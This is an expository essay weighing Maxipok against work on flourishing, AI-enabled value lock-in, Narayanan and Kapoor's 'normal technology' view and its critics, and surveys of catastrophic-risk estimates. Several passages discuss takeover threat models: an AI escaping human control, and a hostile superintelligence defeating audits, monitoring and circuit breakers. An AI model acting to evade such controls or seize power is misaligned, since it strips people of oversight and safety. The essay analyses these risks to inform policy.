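A limit on how good a future can be does not limit how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine the whole solar system filled with beings in agony, and then ten times as many of them. The second case seems many times worse, perhaps ten times. Futures in which humanity survives could therefore differ enormously in how bad they are, and making the worst ones less bad could be the most valuable thing to do.

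Limiting how good the future can be, but not how bad, has a very strange implication. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get, while suffering adds up without limit across all the others, even a one in 10²² chance that someone fills the universe with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. Limiting badness too would avoid this, but it would mean accepting that, beyond some point, multiplying the number of tortured beings by ten makes things hardly any worse.

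### Whether only the best uses of resources matter

The third defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is the hedonium that Shulman described. In their precise version, other worthwhile uses produce on average less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources.

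Future people will not arrange matter at random, so the fact that most possible arrangements are worthless is only weak evidence that the future will be. Most possible arrangements of matter are not cars either, but General Motors can make cars because it arranges matter deliberately.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a factor of two is far less than a thousand. Perceived brightness and loudness also grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. But people did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so our best moments may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.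 MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Their next argument works even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else. Different groups may control different parts of space. If groups devoted to the best use hold 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and if they hold 31%, it has about 31%. A small change in who has power when settlement begins could therefore bring a large and lasting gain without preventing an existential catastrophe.

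This argument is more convincing for a few large groups than for many small ones. If thousands of independent groups divided space among themselves, the total would depend on the average of their values, and nobody today could easily change that average.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty about Dichotomy counts against it. Suppose the world government reduces the future's value by 5% only if Dichotomy is false, and let *c* be the probability that it is false. The expected value with the government is then 1 − 0.05*c*, which is below the 0.99 expected without it whenever *c* is above 20%. Even someone who is 70% confident in Dichotomy should therefore reject the world government. Maxipok gives the right answer here only if Dichotomy is at least 80% likely, and none of the three defences seems strong enough to justify that much confidence.

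The calculation assumes that a good future is worth the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If good futures are worth far more on the valorium view, that view might deserve more weight than its probability alone would give it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better would outweigh one on which they are a thousand times better, and a theory with a factor of ten billion would outweigh both. They suspect that any method of comparing theories that has this result gives too much weight to theories on which enormous value is possible.

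### How AI could lock in values and power

Another possible defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Empires, religions and constitutions have come and gone, so perhaps any improvement we make now will eventually disappear too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change. Society could settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball settles in one slot after moving unpredictably for a while.

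He adopts Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's definition of lock-in. A feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a certain time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after a lock-in, but only within a narrower range of possibilities.

AI could produce lock-in because it removes several limits that rulers have always faced. Suppose a single dominant government wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and put it in charge of the police and military robots. It could store copies of the system in many places so that no accident or attack destroys them all. From time to time, it could reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted from their purpose, as though American judges could still consult the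 people who wrote the US Constitution.

Death would no longer limit a ruler's power. If Stalin could have made digital copies of himself, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with them. A later dictator who could design new citizens to be loyal would not need to watch them. Values could also last without a single power winning, because distance may make a star system so easy to defend that its first owners keep it indefinitely.

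In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes how a short period of control could become permanent, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a dictator who is secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive before those years are up.

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgements, and he gives no model for checking the figure of a third.

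He has a better argument against people who think we cannot predict the value of surviving futures but still give priority to preventing an AI takeover. An AI system that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. To consider this bad for the long run, they have to judge that civilisation worse than ours. They must then explain why they can make this comparison but cannot compare, say, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. They could answer that humans resemble one another far more than they resemble machines, but this would only make the second comparison harder.

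### Survival multiplied by flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, estimates how much room there is for improvement. MacAskill treats the value of the future as *S* × *F*. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future's value.

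In his main example, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Making survival certain would gain 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates, including a more optimistic view of flourishing from *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026).

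| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The larger ratios are a little misleading. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so full flourishing would turn a one-in-10,000 outcome into a certainty. Comparing equal proportional changes is more useful. Because the value is a product, raising either factor by a quarter raises the total by a quarter, so going from 80% to certain survival is worth exactly as much as raising *F* from 10% to 12.5%. The second change is larger than it sounds, because it means making the whole long-term future 25% better on average.

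Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the model suggests, because the worlds that need saving may be the badly run ones. In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%. But if a catastrophe would have happened without our efforts, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The expected *F* in the worlds we save is then only 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

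MacAskill adds that another civilisation might replace ours after extinction. He thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, he suggests, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. The possibility of replacement lowers the value of ensuring survival but does not make flourishing any easier to achieve.

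The supplement then guesses that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Together, these guesses imply that work on flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. Yet the supplement concludes only that the two are at least roughly comparable in value. That caution seems right, since the least certain guess is about whether anyone can make progress on flourishing.

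### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

A rule of thumb such as Maxipok can be useful despite a few counterexamples. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi replaced it with a much stricter principle. Under their version, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best for survival. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted this even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. Before giving up the original rule, he would want practical guidance that works better, not just proof that better actions exist.

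He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most lock-ins that would move us away from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. They would therefore be existential catastrophes, which followers of Maxipok already aim to prevent. A follower of Maxipok and a reader persuaded by MacAskill and Assadi could then both work against permanent dictatorship. They would still disagree about smaller losses, such as the 5% in the world-government example, and about improvements to futures that are already good.

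Survival is also easier to agree on than flourishing. Rival governments can promise not to destroy the world without sharing a view of how people should live in it. The supplement estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all, based on the government's value of about $10 million for each life. Hardly anyone would pay much to ensure that people put other solar systems to good use. Flourishing is therefore more neglected, but it is also harder to gather support for.

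In response, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, his term for a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, different moral views can flourish, many options remain open, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. Rival groups could support such a state for different reasons. But keeping options open is not entirely neutral, because someone has to stop the groups that want to close them.

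### Whether attempts to steer the future would work

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill accepts that the case for this work depends on finding concrete things to do, and that nobody has examined his suggestions in depth. MacAskill and Assadi would give priority to any "grand challenge", meaning an event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their proposals include:

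- treaties on space and digital minds that lapse unless governments renew them
- a temporary ban on claiming resources in space
- institutions that prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI

The supplement also proposes choosing the goals of AI systems so that even a system that escaped human control would produce a fairly good future.

Work on improving the futures in which humanity survives may come too late, because new fields of research take years to develop. According to the supplement, this field looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. But preventing AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now work on it.

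The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic doubt when he reviewed MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that immortality does not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change greatly, and software does not age but still decays. The later proposal to check an AGI against its stored original partly answers this, but a system that keeps its original goals may still interpret them differently as it learns more about the world.

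Hanson also warns that efforts to prevent the lock-in of values could cause it. In his book, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, with limits on competition between nations in the meantime. Hanson thinks any central power strong enough to enforce this could lock in its own values. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, but Hanson says he overlooks how dangerous those institutions could be. The hypothetical world government that MacAskill and Assadi later described illustrates Hanson's point well, since it removes one danger but makes authoritarian rule permanent.

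Attempts to improve humanity's chances of survival can backfire too. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that we don't know whether slowing AI down or pressing on to solve alignment first would reduce the risk. But people who disagree about that can still recognise success, because humanity will still be here, whereas a society that had locked in the wrong values might never realise its mistake.

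## The case for planning around the most likely outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor would plan around the median outcome, which they describe in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as AI spreading gradually under human control. They have not put a probability on this forecast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that its effects are minor or predictable. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that the harm some chatbots did to users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not materialised.

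### Why the effects would take decades

On their account, a technology passes through four stages before it changes society. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates them with software:

- Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
- Product development: companies build something useful with it, such as an AI code editor.
- Adoption: individuals learn to use the product, for example to write simple apps.
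- Reorganisation: firms, habits and laws change to take full advantage of it.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but mistakes on the road can kill, so companies had to expand their trials gradually, which took more than two decades.

AI adoption is slow where errors can do serious harm. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

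Reorganising work around a new technology can be the slowest part of adopting it. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had raised productivity only slightly. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 10 and 20 years, or 35 in all. If AI made the first stage, invention, instantaneous, the total would fall only to 33 years. If it also made the second stage, product development, instantaneous, the total would fall to 30. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

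The calculation changes if AI also shortens the later stages. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters, above all the AI companies, will set the pace. These companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but many doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most medical uses are mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that having access to a tool doesn't mean using it well.

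The AI Futures Project also points out that teenagers learn to drive in months. The decades that self-driving cars needed may therefore reflect how inefficiently current systems learn rather than a permanent limit. This is a good objection to the speed limit on products but a weaker one to the limit on reorganisation, because even if a system learns quickly, courts, regulators and professions still need time to change their rules, unless the system can persuade them to move faster.

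### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit the power they give to a capable system by auditing it before use, monitoring it, restricting its access to what a task requires, and building in circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. People would spend an increasing share of their work specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results.

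They also doubt that AI will greatly surpass people who use AI. Chess rewards fast calculation, but they think trained teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there. Human forecasting has improved markedly since the 1980s, so the best forecasters of that time had not reached the limit.

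The two groups disagree about control for the same reason. The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and monitoring can manage systems of roughly human ability, but it compares a hostile superintelligence to a national spy agency, which can defeat the precautions that stop ordinary hackers. The disagreement then depends on whether such a system is possible, and evidence from today's weaker systems cannot settle that.

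### Why they distrust estimates of catastrophe

A forecast of the median outcome is not by itself a reason for a government to ignore unlikely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor begin their policy argument with the conflict between controlling powerful AI and distributing it widely. Keeping AI in few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed many computers to worms in the 2000s. Restricting access also means fewer independent researchers can examine the model for dangers.

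A government could try to settle this conflict by comparing expected costs. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three methods of estimating the necessary probabilities and argue that nobody can justify the estimates to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events in the past, as car insurers do. There is no suitable reference class for human extinction by AI, meaning no set of past events similar enough to learn from. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are almost no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

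Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In one careful forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among expert forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't show which forecasters exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it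 would take about a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first is better. This assumes logarithmic scoring, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

Much of that enormous number comes from the design of the comparison. Suppose instead that both forecasters answer the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and the second forecaster's minimum, ε. The first then gains about ε/4 per question on average, with a variance of about ε/4. A 95% chance of being ahead requires roughly

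1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 11/ε

questions, or about 1,100 when ε is 1%. Forecasters could realistically build up such a record for moderately rare events. For a minimum of one in a million they would need about 11 million questions, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof.

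Critics reply that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that its authors expected restrictions on AI to increase existential risk, a claim just as hard to establish. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities for unique events, including in policy, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024).

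The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust without demanding a precise model of how that would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But a 2% chance was a good reason to take those measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about AI, so a risk can be speculative in their sense and still deserve attention.

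### The argument from legitimacy

Their other objection, which would apply even if the estimates were somewhat better, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two forecasters announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, the public would rightly ask for reasons before accepting any sacrifice. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, would likewise burden particular companies and researchers, and the government would owe them an explanation they could assess.

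The principle explains why they treat spending and prohibition differently. Paying for better defences against cyberattacks uses tax money but doesn't restrict developers, while a licensing requirement can stop someone from building a system.

The AI Futures Project asks whether laws against bias in AI, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, would pass the same test, since beliefs about bias are also controversial. Developers impose on the public too. A company that builds a system some experts consider deadly exposes everyone to that risk, and people can reasonably reject the company's assurance that the system is safe. The argument from legitimacy is a reason not to impose unjustified restrictions on developers, but it needs a further principle to explain why the public must accept an unjustified risk. It is most convincing when a restriction is severe and the case for it depends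 on a number nobody can explain.

### Resilience and the four groups of measures

If people will go on disagreeing about the future, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, governments should prefer robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, when their main assumptions prove wrong. Their general strategy is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They divide the measures into four groups:

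1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for good decisions, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules and international cooperation.
3. Preparing direct defences, including early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
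4. Spreading AI and authority over it widely, by promoting competition and open models and by having several regulators instead of one.

They intend the first three groups to help whatever happens with AI, and call them "no regret" policies. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing this fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

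The argument is weakest for the fourth group, which supports open models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions partly because they would do harm if AI is a normal technology, yet by their own account open models could do harm if it is not. A government can end a research grant or replace a regulator, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Being ready to change course is therefore a good safeguard for most of their proposals but a poor one for open models. A planner who took robustness seriously could adopt the first three groups immediately and decide on each open release separately.

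### Extraordinary intervention

The economic half of their view has persuaded some people who reject the safety half. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the original essay and finds that the economy has fit it so far. He notes that bubbles, monopolies and an early period of poor safety are normal for a new technology. But he concludes that a government could have to keep some AI products off the market, because AI can acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee.

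Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call government intervention more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
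- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't rule such measures out, but a measure needs stronger justification for each mark it has. A licensing law passed by Congress, for example, would have the first two marks but not the third.

Their main practical objection is that restrictions on access to AI would be hard to keep up. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The basic techniques of AI are widely known, and open models follow the best closed ones within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to control more and more of what people publish, sell and research.

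Narayanan and Kapoor also cite earlier overreactions. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to share bomb-making instructions online. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These cases show that governments sometimes restrict a useful technology too much, but not how often. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that Americans accepted greater government powers after the invention of dynamite.

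### Misuse does not wait for adoption

In the same essay they concede that an attacker can use AI without going through slow organisational change. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against misuse. Safety depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

They are fairly hopeful about this balance between attackers and defenders. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. These programs helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and improved how they distributed fixes. Building a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against plotters who never use AI.

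But defences do take time to adopt. A criminal can try a new model the day it appears, while a hospital has to find money, hire staff and replace old equipment. Suppose a hospital needs two years to protect itself and restrictions delay a dangerous ability by six months. The hospital would still be exposed for 18 months, instead of 24. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that limiting access might help in the short run. They say the urgent priority is to use any such delay to strengthen defences.

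Strengthening defences requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at all of these. They think this is why drastic action by the president looks tempting, and they propose repairing the normal process instead. This may be right in the long run, but a plan for the most likely future should also account for how the government is most likely to act, and it may keep underfunding defences.

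### What a median leaves out

A median can hide how different the other possibilities are. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, which implies that the plausible futures form separate clusters. If ordinary AI has a 70% probability and something radically different has 30%, the median falls among the ordinary futures, however good or bad the radically different ones would be.

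People routinely insure against events they do not expect. If a house has a one in 500 chance of burning down this year, an owner who buys insurance will most likely lose the premium, but most owners still buy it. The comparison is imperfect, because insurers have records they can use to set a fair price and homeowners can decline the policy. Still, the first three groups of resilience measures are a kind of insurance, and they are worth funding for other reasons. The dispute is over whether they provide enough protection. Whistleblower laws and incident reports could reveal a dangerous system but would not stop one that people could no longer switch off.

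The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who doubted in early March 2020 that the coronavirus would become a disaster. Those doubters relied on the sound general rule that the world seldom changes quickly, while others extrapolated the growth in cases. One example chosen with hindsight proves little, and the Project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the pandemic does show what can happen when people treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

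### Acting without stated probabilities

Declining to estimate a risk doesn't remove it from a decision. Suppose a restriction costs *C* and would lower the probability of a catastrophe from *p* to (1 − *e*)*p*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. On expected cost alone, the restriction is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

A restriction that costs 1 and halves the risk of losing 1,000 is worth imposing only if that risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%, whether or not anyone states a number.

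Narayanan and Kapoor could answer in two ways. First, a government may have reasons other than expected cost to reject restrictions, such as legitimacy, just as it may refuse to imprison people for crimes they might commit. Second, if restrictions make catastrophe more likely, then *e* is negative and no value of *p* can justify them. The second answer would be decisive if true, but it is an estimate about an unprecedented situation, open to the same doubts as any other. Their case is stronger when they recommend measures whose other benefits already exceed their cost, because the threshold is then zero.

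### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the people at the AI Futures Project who wrote it, though the two sides appear to be natural opponents. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the most capable people.

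Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* authors that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the arrival of strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Both sides thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

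They also agree on a good deal of policy. The Asterisk Magazine statement supports independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Neither side would let current AI control critical systems on its own, and both consider alignment unsolved. They disagree about how much the lack of a solution matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to work, while *AI 2027* predicts that those will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

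One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, yet in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But in mathematics a computer can check every step without experiments, customers or regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply mainly where progress needs all three.

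AI that automates AI research would be a more direct test. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which such self-improvement might cause. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. AI companies would probably be the first to know if that changed. Both sides warn that rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic, and they want companies to publish their capability trends and safety incidents. A government that intends to plan for normal AI and change course if necessary would need that information early.

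## How likely the extreme outcomes are

Planning for the most likely future, or insuring against unlikely ones, requires some idea of the odds. Researchers have asked economists, AI developers, forecasters and safety specialists to estimate them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can justify such probabilities. Their objection applies to all the answers, but the surveys show what informed people believe and where they disagree.

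### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
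- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

An ability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, but wide adoption could come later.

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%. Yet every group's median forecast was for the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, not far above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

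Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the economy to grow only 3.5% a year, about as fast as the United States grew in the 1990s. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the wealth, as they last did in 1939. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' main forecast.

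Some economists expected adoption to be slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor did. Others cited an ageing population or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. But the economists were unsure about the rapid case. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year. Over 24 years, the economy would grow by about a quarter at 1% a year and become five times as large at 7%.

These forecasts are good evidence of what economists consider the central scenario, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think the extremes are. The median growth forecast can stay at 2.5% even if every economist gives extinction a 5% chance. Output is also a poor measure of the best outcomes, since an extra century of healthy life need not add much to yearly growth. Some economists mentioned existential risk, war and social collapse when explaining their forecasts, and some who forecast high growth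 doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure.

### Disagreement about effects rather than speed

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about AI's long-run economic effects comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and little of it from different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 2.4% growth otherwise, but one expects 2% growth in the rapid case and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose two others agree that rapid progress would bring 3.5% growth, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 30%. Their forecasts differ by only 0.25 × 1.1, or about 0.3 points.

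After a run of impressive new models, everyone could therefore agree that AI progress is rapid and still disagree widely about economic growth. The published research is just as divided. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

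### Optimists who fear disaster and pessimists who hope

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

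The surveyed researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance of extremely good outcomes and a 5% chance of extremely bad ones. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

However, the survey's example of an extremely bad outcome, human extinction, is more extreme than its example of an extremely good one, rapid growth in human flourishing. A world with excellent medicine and little poverty might qualify as extremely good even if no one lived for 1,400 years, so the medians do not show that Bostrom's upside is twice as likely as extinction.

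AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later round, the 2024 survey, and sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents had preferred slower progress. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys had different respondents and asked different questions.

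### Who answers

Estimates of the worst outcomes vary widely between groups. The lowest in the table below come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite. The AI safety leaders were 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk and agreed to publish their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the figures for a Harvard audience surveyed before the event.

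| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
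| Harvard audience | Adapted from the AI researchers' question | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Much of this variation is a selection effect. People who think the danger is small seldom work on reducing it or attend talks about it. The summit's organisers acknowledged this, and a critic complained that they had invited people partly for their shared views. Even so, the leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Selection can also lower estimates, since people who think AI research is likely to kill everyone may avoid the field.

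Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The team paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%. Even if every researcher who did not reply would have answered zero, the mean would be about 1.4%, which is high for an outcome that includes extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was not full of campaigners, but many of the answers may have been quick guesses.

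The estimate also depends on whether a planner uses the median or the mean. For the AI researchers' extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A planner who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a few very high estimates contribute a lot of expected harm. The median limits their influence. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from zero to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' average of about 10% is hardly independent evidence, since they learned from what people had written.

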